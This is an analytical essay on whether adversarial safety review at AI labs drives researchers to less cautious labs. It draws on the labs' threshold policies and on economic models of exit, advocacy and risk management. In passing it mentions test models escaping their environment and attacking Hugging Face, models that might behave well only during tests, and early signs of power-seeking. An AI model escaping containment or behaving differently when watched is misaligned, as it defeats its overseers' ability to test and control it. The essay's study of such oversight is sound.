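# Whether adversarial safety review drives researchers to less cautious AI labs

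## Who reviews AI models inside the companies that build them

Companies that develop the most capable AI models check each new one for dangerous abilities before the public can use it. For instance, they test whether the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, break into well-defended computers, or work around the people supervising it. Employees of the company that built the model do most of this checking.

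Builders are the researchers and engineers who make models more capable or turn them into products. Reviewers judge whether a model, a product or a research paper is safe to proceed with. Some employers use adversarial review, in which they assign reviewers to find reasons to delay, change or stop the builders' work, and judge the reviewers on how well they do it.

People disagree about whether adversarial review makes AI safer. Critics say it mainly frustrates capable builders, who leave for labs that check less, so the same work continues with fewer precautions. Defenders reply that a company under commercial pressure needs staff whose job is to object, because nobody else will. Others take a middle position, in which builders and reviewers agree on a limit beforehand and work to it. The claim that builders leave for less cautious labs is empirical and could be false.

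### From training run to release

The teams that build a new model start with pre-training, in which engineers train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Nick Joseph, head of training at the AI company Anthropic, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in May 2024 that this step had historically taken maybe 99% of the computing in many cases. Other teams of builders then fine-tune the model into an assistant. Builders also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked.

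The best-known check is release review, which is done internally before a model reaches users. Its tests are fairly concrete. For Claude 3, Joseph said, Anthropic asked the model multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons, then ran trials to see whether people with access to Claude did significantly better at relevant tasks than people with a search engine. Other tasks, such as planting an exploit in a popular open-source codebase, tested for early signs that the model could spread on its own.

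What a company does with the results depends on its threshold policy, which states in advance which model abilities trigger specific safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. At Critical, the policy requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has determined what safeguards would be adequate.

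At OpenAI, staff run automated tests on the model and put the results into a Capabilities Report. This goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from several parts of the company, who judge whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper tests. If it has crossed one, they also read a Safeguards Report, which covers how the harm could come about and how well each safeguard works. They can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose different conditions. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. For two 2025 models, o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that the group found neither had reached the High threshold in any area, so the process didn't require a Safeguards Report.

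By August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its model Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Separately, OpenAI models under test had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives both events as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold without a date for resuming. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* formally rated the model Critical. OpenAI's reason was that Astra, if given suitable tools, could discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of hardened systems and work out how to attack them, with no need for step-by-step human direction. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and it has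 since been released to the public.

OpenAI had not said who decided on the August slowdown, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether reviewers forced it or builders and executives chose it themselves, which makes it harder to work out what review achieves.

Reviewers now also start work well before a model is released. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the company's safeguards into three stages: research, use inside the company, and release outside it. During research, OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Reviewers start early because a model can do damage before its release, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

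Companies also let outside testers study their models, but the companies set the terms. Some people interviewed for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* had days to study a model instead of the weeks they once had. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organisation METR, told Axios that because companies grant access voluntarily, testers "have to stay on their good side". These limits make outside testers a weak substitute for internal reviewers.

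### Who decides at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's main document is a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months, with extra analyses in between for significantly more capable models. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July, internal experts draft the report and colleagues comment on any weak methods or gaps in the analysis. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors. The board and the trust need to approve the decision only when the case for going ahead leans heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway. The trust can also request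 an outside review, and it approves the choice of outside reviewers.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. A February 2026 rewrite kept the freedom to pause but dropped the promise to do so regardless of what rivals do. Anthropic's stated reason is that if one developer stops alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The argument that adversarial review drives researchers to less cautious labs applies much the same reasoning to individual employees.

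OpenAI's leadership decides on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this to TNW and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. According to TNW, nobody disputes that senior staff within existing teams now hold these responsibilities. In August, OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

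Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, publishes the least about who makes the decisions. It tests new frontier models before their first external release, except for low-risk releases such as access for a few trusted testers. If a model reaches a "critical capability level", staff must also produce a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows release only once "the appropriate governance function" accepts that risk. Its governance section is one paragraph long and names no committee or officer. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, calls the section thin, which seems fair. Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026) noted that the April edition of the framework, cited here, was still the newest in September.

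*Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reported that Google would also move 90 specialists who assess the risks of Gemini, its family of models, from DeepMind to the division that handles public policy and government relations in September 2026. *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Digital Journal, 2026) reported that a month later Google at first released its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, only to a restricted group, so a review can lead to a limited release as well as to approval or rejection.

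All three companies can take rivals into account. Google considers the safeguards on other public models when it judges how much risk its own model would add. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI announces the change, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stays more protective than that developer. As a result, if a builder left and helped a careless rival catch up, the reviewers who stayed might end up applying a looser standard.

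### What makes review more or less adversarial

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no veto, so it has to persuade whoever makes the decision. OpenAI also asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which makes its review far from adversarial. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is closer to holding a veto, since the job includes approving development and release decisions. But the policy has no rule for resolving a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive, which is when a veto would matter.

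OpenAI has the clearest stop rule of the three labs, and it involves no committee. Since August 2026, when OpenAI's monitoring flags a process as a possible security problem, the safety and research teams have had 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the process halts, eWeek reported.

Advice can still influence decisions if enough people see it. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously and shares the full Risk Report with at least 200 employees, so other employees will know if an executive overrules a reviewer.

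Companies also have to choose where to place reviewers, and TNW's article on OpenAI describes the trade-off. A central team's warnings can be filed and ignored, and the people writing them are not close to the models. Putting specialists inside engineering teams brings the analysis closer to the work, but then no single team sees the whole picture, and the people making the decisions belong to the teams shipping the product. Google's reorganisation distances reviewers from the builders, but Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes fears that they will lose access and independence. A department that manages relations with governments may have its own reasons to prefer favourable findings.

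Pay is the hardest of these choices to observe from outside. A reviewer whose bonus depends on launches has a reason to approve them, while a bonus based on problems found encourages reviewers to find more, including trivial ones. Reviewers who own company shares gain from a successful product whatever the bonus formula. Anthropic bars organisations that review its Risk Reports from having a financial interest in the company, a standard that salaried staff could never meet. A threshold policy may reduce the conflict by making revenue depend on safeguards, so that builders also want the safety work finished.

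### The three lines of defence

Risk managers in banking and other industries have a standard way of dividing these roles, called the "three lines of defence". The first line is the people who take a risk, and they remain responsible for it. The second is a separate function that oversees them. The third is independent auditors, who check that the first two have done their jobs and report to the board so that managers can't suppress the findings.

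Suppose a lab wants to release a coding assistant that is also good at finding security flaws. The builders limit which systems it can reach and test whether it refuses to help attackers. Reviewers from the oversight function decide how much hacking ability is acceptable, rerun some of the tests and challenge the builders' account of the results. Months later, an auditor checks the records of several releases to see whether the reviewers saw the test results before the lab set the launch date, and whether anyone overruled them.

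Adversarial review is one way to carry out the oversight function, but a lab can have oversight without it. The audit function looks less developed. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own main procedures, but the review doesn't assess whether its decisions were good. At OpenAI, specialists who work inside the teams they assess are partly overseers and partly risk-takers, roles that the scheme is meant to keep separate.

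### Who leaves, and over what

An employee who dislikes how a lab handles risk can argue for change from within or choose exit, which means leaving or credibly threatening to leave. Press coverage tends to group all departures together. TNW's article on the Preparedness team also mentions an executive who left to start something new, another who stepped back because of illness, and at least seven researchers who went to Meta the year before. Very little of this relates to review. Among the people who do leave over review, three grievances are easy to confuse.

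One case is the person who builds something and wants people to use it, but a reviewer or an executive won't allow it. The standard example is the Google researchers who left after the company declined to release their chatbot.

A reviewer who leaves because a warning was ignored has nearly the opposite complaint, that review had too little force. Jan Leike ran OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and left in 2024 saying that the company neglected safety in favour of "shiny products". Giving reviewers more power might have kept such a person, so it is a mistake to count the departure as a harm caused by strict review.

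Many labs also run publication review, where they check research internally before making it public, often to protect commercial secrets. A researcher who loses credit for a discovery this way may well complain about "review" in the same words as a developer whose work was blocked, even though safety reviewers may never have seen the paper.

Only the builder whose work was blocked directly fits the argument that review drives researchers away. Losing reviewers can also do harm by weakening a lab's checks, but that is a different argument and calls for a different remedy. Some moves fit none of these descriptions. For example, Dylan Scandinaro, who ran OpenAI's Preparedness team, left Anthropic in February 2026 because OpenAI recruited him.

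The departure argument therefore holds only if review causes builders to leave who would otherwise have stayed, and if they then go to a less cautious lab. A less cautious lab is one that accepts more risk per model released, judged by its published safety practice rather than its reputation. Builders who leave for more money don't support the argument, because they would have gone anyway, and neither do those who join a lab with equally strict checks.

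## The case that a team paid to object sends builders to faster labs

Suppose a builder finishes a model in March, and reviewers hold it until June while they look for ways people could misuse it. If a rival releases something similar in May, the builder loses the credit for being first. After this happens a few times, the builder may start considering jobs at faster labs.

Review delays everyone, but builders differ in how much they mind. Those who take the risks seriously will put up with a three-month wait and may even welcome it, while those who think the risks are exaggerated will see it as wasted time, especially if reviewers are appraised on how many problems they find. Only builders whom rivals want to hire can leave for another lab. So the first to leave tend to be sought-after researchers who worry little about risk, and they go where they can release their work. Noam Shazeer and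 Daniel De Freitas, the researchers behind Google's blocked chatbot, are the usual example.

The rival lab gains the departing builders' skill and whatever they remember about which experiments worked. The builders do much the same work there with fewer checks. Managers at their old lab see progress slowing and relax review to keep everyone else. If this is right, reviewers could judge every model correctly and still leave the world worse off.

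### Leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the general problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes them complain for longer before they leave. Hirschman worried that easy exit weakens voice. When a state school gets worse, for example, the parents who care most about teaching move their children first, and the school loses the parents most likely to get the head teacher to act.

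The builders who care most about shipping would be the first to leave a cautious AI lab, and they also argue hardest against review. The remaining staff would object to review less, so it should become easier to defend at that lab, which complicates the argument from departures. The departures would also widen the gap in caution between the two labs, since the faster lab would speed up as the cautious one became more careful.

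Managers will loosen review instead only if they are worried about further departures. The political scientist Gehlbach, in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, treats exit as a costly step that leaders can sometimes prevent by changing policy. Voice is also costly, but it gets members a share of what everyone saves when nobody leaves. A builder with a good outside offer therefore has some power over review without leaving. Managers might drop a rule after an informal conversation with one such builder, and a count of departures would not show it.

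Reviewers and cautious builders can also threaten to leave for more cautious labs. Managers probably listen to whichever group they would find harder to replace.

### How competition for talent rewards risk

The best-known formal model of job-hopping and risk is from a banking paper, *Seeking Alpha* (Acharya, Pagano and Volpin, 2012). "Alpha" is finance jargon for the ability to earn high returns without taking high risks. A reckless trader without alpha can look identical to a talented one for years by earning the same returns through risks that only show up later, when the trader may work somewhere else.

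In the model, each manager starts one project per period, and each project takes two periods to play out. A safe project earns y whoever runs it. A risky project earns x in its first period. In the second, a good manager loses nothing and a bad one loses c. A share p of managers are good, but at first nobody knows which ones, including the managers themselves. Acharya and colleagues assume that

x − (1 − p)c > y > x − c

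The left half means that a risky project is the better choice for a manager of unknown ability, and the right half means that a manager the firm knows to be bad should run safe projects.

For illustration, let x = 10, y = 6, c = 6 and p = 0.5. An untested manager on a risky project earns the firm 7 on average. Once the firm has sorted its managers, the good ones earn it 10 on risky projects and the bad ones earn it 6 on safe projects, for an average of 8.

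If managers can't change employers, the firm sorts them by ability. Everyone runs risky projects until their ability shows, and then the bad managers switch to safe projects. The firm pays everybody the same over a career, so the good managers subsidise the bad ones. This suits risk-averse managers who don't yet know whether they are good or bad.

If managers can change firms, rivals will offer a proven good manager the full 10, so a firm that pays everyone 8 would lose its good managers and could no longer subsidize the bad ones who stay. An untested manager can stay, learn how good they are and earn either 10 or 6 from then on, or leave before the result comes in and earn 7 elsewhere, still untested. When a manager leaves early, the firm sells the unfinished project, and nobody learns how good the manager was.

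So some managers keep changing jobs. With each extra period of job-hopping, a very good manager loses 3 and a very bad one gains only 1, but sufficiently risk-averse managers will accept that trade as insurance against turning out to be bad. Meanwhile, bad managers keep starting risky projects they should never have been given, and the average manager earns 7 instead of the 8 they would earn if managers were sorted by ability.

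Firms can resist by withholding all pay until the end of a career and cancelling it for anyone who quits. This works as long as careers last no more than

3 + 2[x − (1 − p)c] / [(1 − p)(x − y)]

periods, which is ten with the numbers above. At exactly ten, a good manager ends up with 70 either way. In a longer career it pays to forfeit the early earnings and go. Limits on withholding pay make the cutoff shorter, while a high enough cost of finding a new job stops the hopping altogether.

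In a later summary, *Excess Risk Taking and Competition for Managerial Talent* (2014), Acharya, Pagano and Volpin describe every firm as offering an "escape route" to the others' employees. They also cite Carola Frydman's study of large US firms, in which the share of top executives who had spent their whole careers at one company fell from 70% in 1940–67 to 30% in 1990–2003.

Part of this applies to AI. A builder could ship a model with a flaw that takes a year to appear, be praised for the model, and move to another lab before anyone sees the flaw. No lab can prevent this on its own while other labs keep hiring.

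The rest of the model fits the departure argument less well. It has no reviewers, and its managers move to hide low ability, whereas the builders in the departure argument move because somebody told them no. *Seeking Alpha* also predicts that untested juniors will move and that proven stars have no reason to, but in the departure argument the stars leave first. Finally, managers in the model stop benefiting from moves if they know their own ability, because the good ones then stay to prove it, and well-known AI researchers presumably have some idea of how good they are.

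The model is also hard to use against review, because its damage comes from risks that stay hidden until the person responsible has left. A competent reviewer who finds a flaw before release shortens that delay. *Seeking Alpha* gives good reason to think that competition for staff encourages risk-taking, but no reason to think that reviewers make this worse.

### Firms that relax oversight to recruit

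*Competition for Managers, Corporate Governance and Incentive Compensation* (Acharya, Gabarro and Volpin, 2011) presents a related model that is a closer match. Firms in the model can keep a manager honest by paying a bonus when things go well or by investing in corporate governance, which here means making it cheaper to remove the manager when things go badly. If good managers are plentiful, strict governance saves money, because a manager who fears dismissal needs a smaller bonus.

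This changes when good managers are scarce. A manager whom every firm wants can take another firm's offer, and that offer sets the least the manager will accept. A firm with strict governance has to pay more to match it, so its shareholders bear the cost of governance and save nothing. Some firms respond by choosing weak governance, high pay and a better manager, while others settle for strict governance and a less able manager. The departure argument is nearly the same, with release review in place of governance.

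Some evidence also supports the model. Acharya, Gabarro and Volpin used data on US companies from 1993 to 2007 and estimated each chief executive's talent from the company's operating performance, after allowing for other influences. They measured governance by a published index and by whether the chief executive also chaired the board. More talented chief executives tended to work under weaker governance and earn more. Governance usually weakened when a company hired a more talented replacement and strengthened when the replacement was less talented.

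The pattern around replacements is the most persuasive part because it compares a company with itself. It still has other explanations, though. For example, a sought-after chief executive may demand the chair for status before taking the job. A chief executive who chairs the board is also in a very different position from an engineer waiting for a biological weapons test. The study shows that companies give up oversight to attract talent at the very top, which makes it plausible that labs do so lower down, but it can't show how often they do.

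An earlier paper, *Corporate Governance Externalities* (Acharya and Volpin, 2010), describes how the pressure spreads. Firms with weak governance offer more generous incentive pay, so well-governed firms have to overpay too, and governance across the economy can end up too low. But the departure argument tends to leave out the option of overpaying. A cautious lab that is losing builders can offer them more money to put up with review, which hurts its profits but doesn't weaken the checks.

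### When only the cautious slow down

People who work on AI safety have made much the same argument about whole companies. Anthropic justified its February 2026 rewrite partly by arguing that responsible developers who paused alone would lose their ability to do safety research. It said this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was describing a possible danger.

Holden Karnofsky, who led that rewrite at Anthropic, gave a personal account of the reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argues that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning", though he doesn't name them. He also quotes METR's first post on threshold policies, which had already raised the worry that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones went as fast as they could. METR proposed an escape clause that would let a developer carry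 on if rivals' work was dangerous enough and other remedies had failed, provided it openly admitted that its own work was no longer safe.

Some of the effects Karnofsky describes occur inside a company, and these are more relevant to review. He writes that when safety rules demand a huge amount of work for a modest benefit, people start following the letter of the rules and ignoring their purpose, and many come to dislike safety work in general. He would rather judge a rule by how much risk it removes per unit of "business pain".

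He also felt enormous pressure at Anthropic to conclude that models lacked certain dangerous abilities, since the old policy would have required a pause if they had them. He doesn't think the company's decisions were unreasonable. But the pressure that strict rules create can undermine them even if no builder leaves, and this may be a bigger problem than departures.

One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disputed Karnofsky's account, calling the change a broken promise and writing that people had made career decisions based on that promise. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such claims, but that he had seen few specifics. If the commenter is right, loosening the rules also drives away staff, and those who leave are the ones who cared about caution.

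The essay *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* applies the argument to individuals. It sorts ways of slowing AI by whom they affect. A law covers everyone, including people who think the danger is nonsense. A voluntary pause covers only companies that are already worried, and a personal decision to stay out of AI covers only the person making it. The essay argues that if everyone who worries about AI stays out of the field, people who don't worry will build it, and the companies building it will hire fewer safety researchers.

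A reply to the essay accepts much of this but adds that the companies would presumably also make less progress without those people. Similarly, a builder who changes labs slows one lab and speeds up another, and the difference between the two effects matters.

If only the developers worried about AI's risks slow down, the others may well take the lead. These writers are talking about companies that pause and worried people who stay away. The departure argument needs its own evidence because it is about builders who aren't worried and who leave because of review.

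### How many departures would cancel the benefit

A made-up example shows what size of effect to look for. Two labs have 100 researchers each. Each researcher's output causes 1 unit of harm at the cautious lab and 2 at the fast one, so the total is 300. Adversarial review at the cautious lab then cuts its harm per researcher to 0.7 and the total to 270.

Then researchers start to leave. Each one who moves takes 0.7 away from the cautious lab's total and adds 2.0 to the fast lab's, for a net increase of 1.3. Review saved 30 units, and 30 / 1.3 is about 23, so 23 departures cancel the gain almost exactly. In general,

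m* = N(h0 − h1)/(hF − h1)

where m* is the number of departures that cancels the benefit and N is the number of researchers at the cautious lab. Harm per researcher there is h0 before review and h1 after it, and hF is harm per researcher at the fast lab. Only departures that review causes count towards m*.

The answer moves a lot with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Harm added per departure | Departures that cancel the gain |
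|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | about 23 |
| Leavers are twice as productive as the average researcher | 2.6 | about 12 |
| Half of the leavers join an equally cautious lab | 0.65 on average | about 46 |
| The fast lab causes 1.2 units per researcher | 0.5 | 60 |
| Each leaver also makes everyone at the fast lab 1% more productive | about 3.3 | about 9 |

If the leavers are twice as productive, the figure halves, because each departure moves two researchers' worth of output. This assumes the cautious lab's total output before anyone leaves stays at 100 researchers' worth. If half the leavers go to an equally cautious lab, the figure doubles, because a move between two labs that both cause 0.7 changes nothing.

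Losing 23 out of 100 researchers because of review alone would be a lot, but defenders of the departure argument can reasonably reply that research talent is very uneven. If those who leave are five times as productive as the average researcher, losing fewer than five of them would have the same effect.

Stricter review can still do net good when more researchers leave. If it removed all harm at the cautious lab, 50 researchers would have to leave before the gain disappeared. But stricter review would presumably also drive more researchers out, and the formula doesn't predict how many.

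Loosening review in response to departures adds more harm. Ten ordinary departures bring total harm from 270 back up to 283. If nervous managers then relax review so that harm per researcher rises from 0.7 to 0.8, the total reaches 292, and most of the benefit of review is lost even though only a tenth of the staff has left.

### What would have to be true

The argument rests on several assumptions, and most of them are open to checking, at least in principle.

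- Review has to cause the departures. If builders leave labs with adversarial review no more often than they leave similar labs without it, the argument fails at the first step.

- The people who leave have to join less cautious labs, which data on moves between labs can test.

- The fast lab has to get more done because of them. If it is short of computing chips and not of people, one more researcher adds less than the example assumes. The same is true if the newcomer takes a job that somebody equally good would have filled. A rival that hired many such builders and released nothing sooner would count against the argument.

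- Review must not attract as many good builders as it drives away. Some people choose a lab because it is careful, and a lab that gained one for every one it lost would have little to worry about.

- Managers have to loosen review because they fear losing builders. They might do it anyway because a competitor has released something or a large customer is impatient. Outsiders will struggle to tell these apart without internal records. This step also isn't essential, since enough departures would cancel the gain on their own.

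- Harm has to add up roughly person by person. If nearly all the danger comes from whichever lab first builds some particular capability, then three departures could matter enormously, or thirty could make no difference because the fast lab is too far behind.

The best evidence against this argument would be a lab that introduced adversarial review, kept its builders, and continued to release competitive models. The best evidence for it would be a group of strong builders who turned down an offer of equal pay to stay at their lab, said they were leaving because of the review, and joined a lab with weaker published safeguards, which then began to move faster.

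## The case for reviewers whose job is to object

Defenders of adversarial review argue that builders want people to use what they have made and executives want revenue. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that researchers and engineers have strong reasons to release models quickly, so they may play down worrying test results, perhaps without realising it. Unless somebody has the job of looking for problems, the lab may learn about them from its users. Defenders accept that such reviewers will annoy some builders.

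### Why one neutral investigator may not look hard enough

A lab could instead ask one impartial person to investigate both sides. The economists Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explain in *Advocates* why that person may investigate only one.

Suppose a lab plans to release a new model to a small group of trusted customers. Evidence of large benefits would justify releasing it to everyone, and evidence that the model helps attackers would justify holding it back. If both turn up, they cancel out and the lab sticks to its plan, just as it would if nobody had found anything.

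The lab can't easily write a contract that rewards good evidence, because nobody knows beforehand what it will look like. The final decision is much easier to observe, so the lab pays the investigator a bonus if the findings change the plan.

Now suppose that a search for benefits has a 60% chance of finding something, and so does a search for dangers. An investigator who searches only one side has a 60% chance of earning the bonus. Searching both sides cuts that to 48%, because a finding on one side often cancels a finding on the other. The investigator would do twice the work for less money on average, and so has a reason to search only one side.

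More generally, let s be the chance that a search succeeds, K what the effort costs the investigator, and W the bonus. One search is worth sW − K and two are worth 2s(1 − s)W − 2K, so the second is worth doing only if

s(1 − 2s)W ≥ K

If s is 0.5 or more, no bonus is large enough. If s is lower, a large enough bonus works, but it is expensive. When s is 0.3 and a search takes $21,000 worth of effort, the bonus has to be $175,000, and the investigator earns $73,500 on average for $42,000 worth of work.

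Hiring two advocates solves the problem. One earns a bonus only if the lab opens the model to everyone, and the other only if the lab holds it back. Each has a reason to search hard on one side and loses nothing by not searching the other. Each needs a bonus of K/[s(1 − s)], or $100,000 in the example. Each earns it 21% of the time, so the lab pays an average of $42,000 for both searches, which equals the cost of the effort. This also works when s is above a half. Courts use much the same arrangement, with one lawyer for each side and a judge or jury to decide.

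AI labs already have advocates for release, since builders usually gain when a model ships. A reviewer who gains from finding problems would balance the search for evidence, which a neutral reviewer would leave tilted toward release.

The argument is weaker where a lab can pay for evidence directly. If it paid one investigator $70,000 for each solid finding, whatever the final decision, that person would search on both sides for the same average cost as two advocates. A security flaw that anyone can reproduce is probably solid enough for such a contract, but it is harder to write one for a judgement about how long a safeguard will survive determined attackers. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension of the theory, also covers contracts that reward the information itself. It concludes that partisans cost less to hire than impartial investigators, especially when each argues one side.

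The order of the searches matters too. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) considers two sides searching at once over a longer period. If one side finds something early, the other will carry on only if it can also earn money for keeping the lab to its original plan, so the lab sometimes pays people who have found nothing. If reviewers start after the builders have finished, the lab can base the reviewers' bonus on what the builders found and avoid overpaying. But then the decision takes longer, or each side has less time to search. According to the departure argument, delay is what drives builders away, so a lab that wants to keep them might do better to pay extra for review that runs alongside development.

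### What advocates keep to themselves

In Dewatripont and Tirole's theory, advocates may hide evidence that helps the other side. A reviewer who tries to break a safeguard might find that it holds up very well. That is a reason to open the model to more people, but the reviewer gains nothing by reporting it. If the builders haven't found any evidence of their own, the lab keeps its limited release even though one of its employees has evidence for a wider one. Builders can likewise hide a test in which the model helped an attacker.

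An impartial investigator might hide evidence as well. Someone who finds good arguments on both sides could suppress those on one side to change the plan and have something to show for the work. A lab can limit this by making people record every test they run, including tests whose results went against them.

Many safety staff probably care more about what happens to the model than about a bonus. *Producing and Manipulating Information* (Dur and Swank, 2001) studies advisers who care about the outcome in this way. An adviser who is already certain that a project is bad makes little effort to investigate, since almost nothing could change the recommendation. Competition between such advisers can also make them less willing to gather information, the opposite of its effect on Dewatripont and Tirole's paid advocates. In Dur and Swank's model, a leader who leans towards going ahead should choose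 an adviser who is more doubtful but still undecided. A lab that followed this advice would avoid reviewers who oppose every release.

### When independent reviewers stop working

Banks made the case for independent reviewers long before AI labs did. The head of risk management at KfW, a German bank, said of a team of such reviewers, "We look at the business from a different angle". In *Financial Risk Management* (2009), Landier, Sraer and Thesmar quote this remark and ask why such independence failed before the financial crisis.

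In their model, a trader picks one of two investments and a risk manager approves or blocks it. An early signal indicates which investment will pay off, and is right with probability q. One investment is riskier, and the trader earns more if it succeeds but loses nothing if it fails. Approval has a cost because the bank can't use the money elsewhere. The trader has to choose before knowing how high that cost will be. For an AI builder, the choice might be between an assistant that controls a customer's whole computer and one that can only edit documents.

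When the signal favours the safer investment, the trader follows it if

q · A(q·vS) · bS > (1 − q) · A((1 − q)·vR) · bR

The trader earns bS if the safe investment succeeds and bR if the risky one does. The risk manager earns vS or vR in the same cases, and A is the chance of approval. Each side of the inequality is the chance of success times the chance of approval times the trader's reward.

A trader who expects the risk manager to block a poorly supported investment is less likely to propose it. Much of the benefit of review may therefore come from deterring weak proposals, which a count of blocked releases would not measure.

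A simple version of the model shows roughly how large this effect is. Suppose an independent risk manager earns the same from either kind of success, and the cost of approval is equally likely to be high or low. The table gives the largest ratio of the trader's reward for a risky success to the reward for a safe one at which the trader still follows the signal.

| Chance that the signal is right | No risk manager | Independent risk manager | Risk manager with the trader's incentives |
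|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 90% | 9 | 81 | 9 |

A risk manager who gains as much from risky successes as the trader does makes no difference. AI reviewers who own shares in their lab probably fall somewhere between that manager and an independent one. Even an independent risk manager helps much less when the signal is poor, which is a problem for AI labs because tests for dangerous abilities can be hard to interpret.

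Risk managers' independence also fails more easily when the trader's rewards rise more steeply with success, or when the risky investment becomes riskier. Both conditions seem likely at a lab where one very capable model could be worth billions. Traders can also buy risk managers off, for instance by offering them a lucrative trading job. At an AI lab, a reviewer who hopes to join a team that builds models has a similar reason to be lenient.

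Landier and colleagues' remedy is to make approval harder whenever early evidence counts against a proposal. A lab could do this by demanding extra safeguards after a bad test result. But this also works less well when the early evidence is weak.

### Who checks the reviewers

Directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them, so they may not notice when reviewers have stopped objecting. Schuett proposes internal audit, the third line of defence, which reports directly to the board. The head of internal audit tells directors how far they can trust what the chief risk officer tells them about how much risk the company is taking.

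Schuett gives several reasons why a lab's safety tests could mislead the board. Staff may not test for some abilities, and results from a test environment may not carry over to real use. The people running the tests are often the ones building the model. A future model might also behave well only during tests. Auditors could ask how staff chose the tests, sit in on discussions of the results, and challenge convenient interpretations. If they had the technical skills, they could also test models for deception, much as Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team does.

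Reviewers whose job is to object could also check whether a lab follows its threshold policy, since the losses from a pause create the kind of pressure that Holden Karnofsky described at Anthropic.

Auditors could also hear from staff who are afraid to speak up. In Schuett's example, an engineer thinks a model is showing early signs of seeking power, but the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer for objecting. The engineer could more safely tell an auditor outside the management chain.

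It is unclear how much difference internal auditors would make. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, reportedly because directors felt he had withheld information from them. Schuett uses the case to show how much depends on what a board knows, but admits that auditors might not have changed the outcome. Studies in other industries link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have auditors.

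Schuett also warns that internal audit adds friction, that managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can spot bad practice. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats friction as one reason not to audit too often. Still, auditors judge the process and don't hold up individual releases, so they should give builders less reason to leave than adversarial reviewers do.

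### Assigned objectors and sincere ones

All of this assumes that a good objection works equally well whoever makes it. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested that assumption by comparing sincere dissenters with devil's advocates, who argue against a group because they were asked to.

Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. They read arguments that the researchers had prepared but that seemed to come from other participants. Two of these others agreed with the participant that compensation should be low. A third, B, either agreed or argued for high compensation. When B disagreed, some participants believed B was sincere, while others believed the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in both cases. Participants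 then listed their thoughts, which the researchers counted and sorted into original ideas and paraphrases of what the participants had read.

The devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held, and prompted little new thinking. This may have been because participants didn't know what the advocate really believed. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, therefore tested three devil's advocates, one known to agree with the assigned argument, one known to disagree with it, and one whose own view was left unstated. They also measured the number and quality of the solutions people came up with. The sincere dissenter did better than all three devil's advocates.

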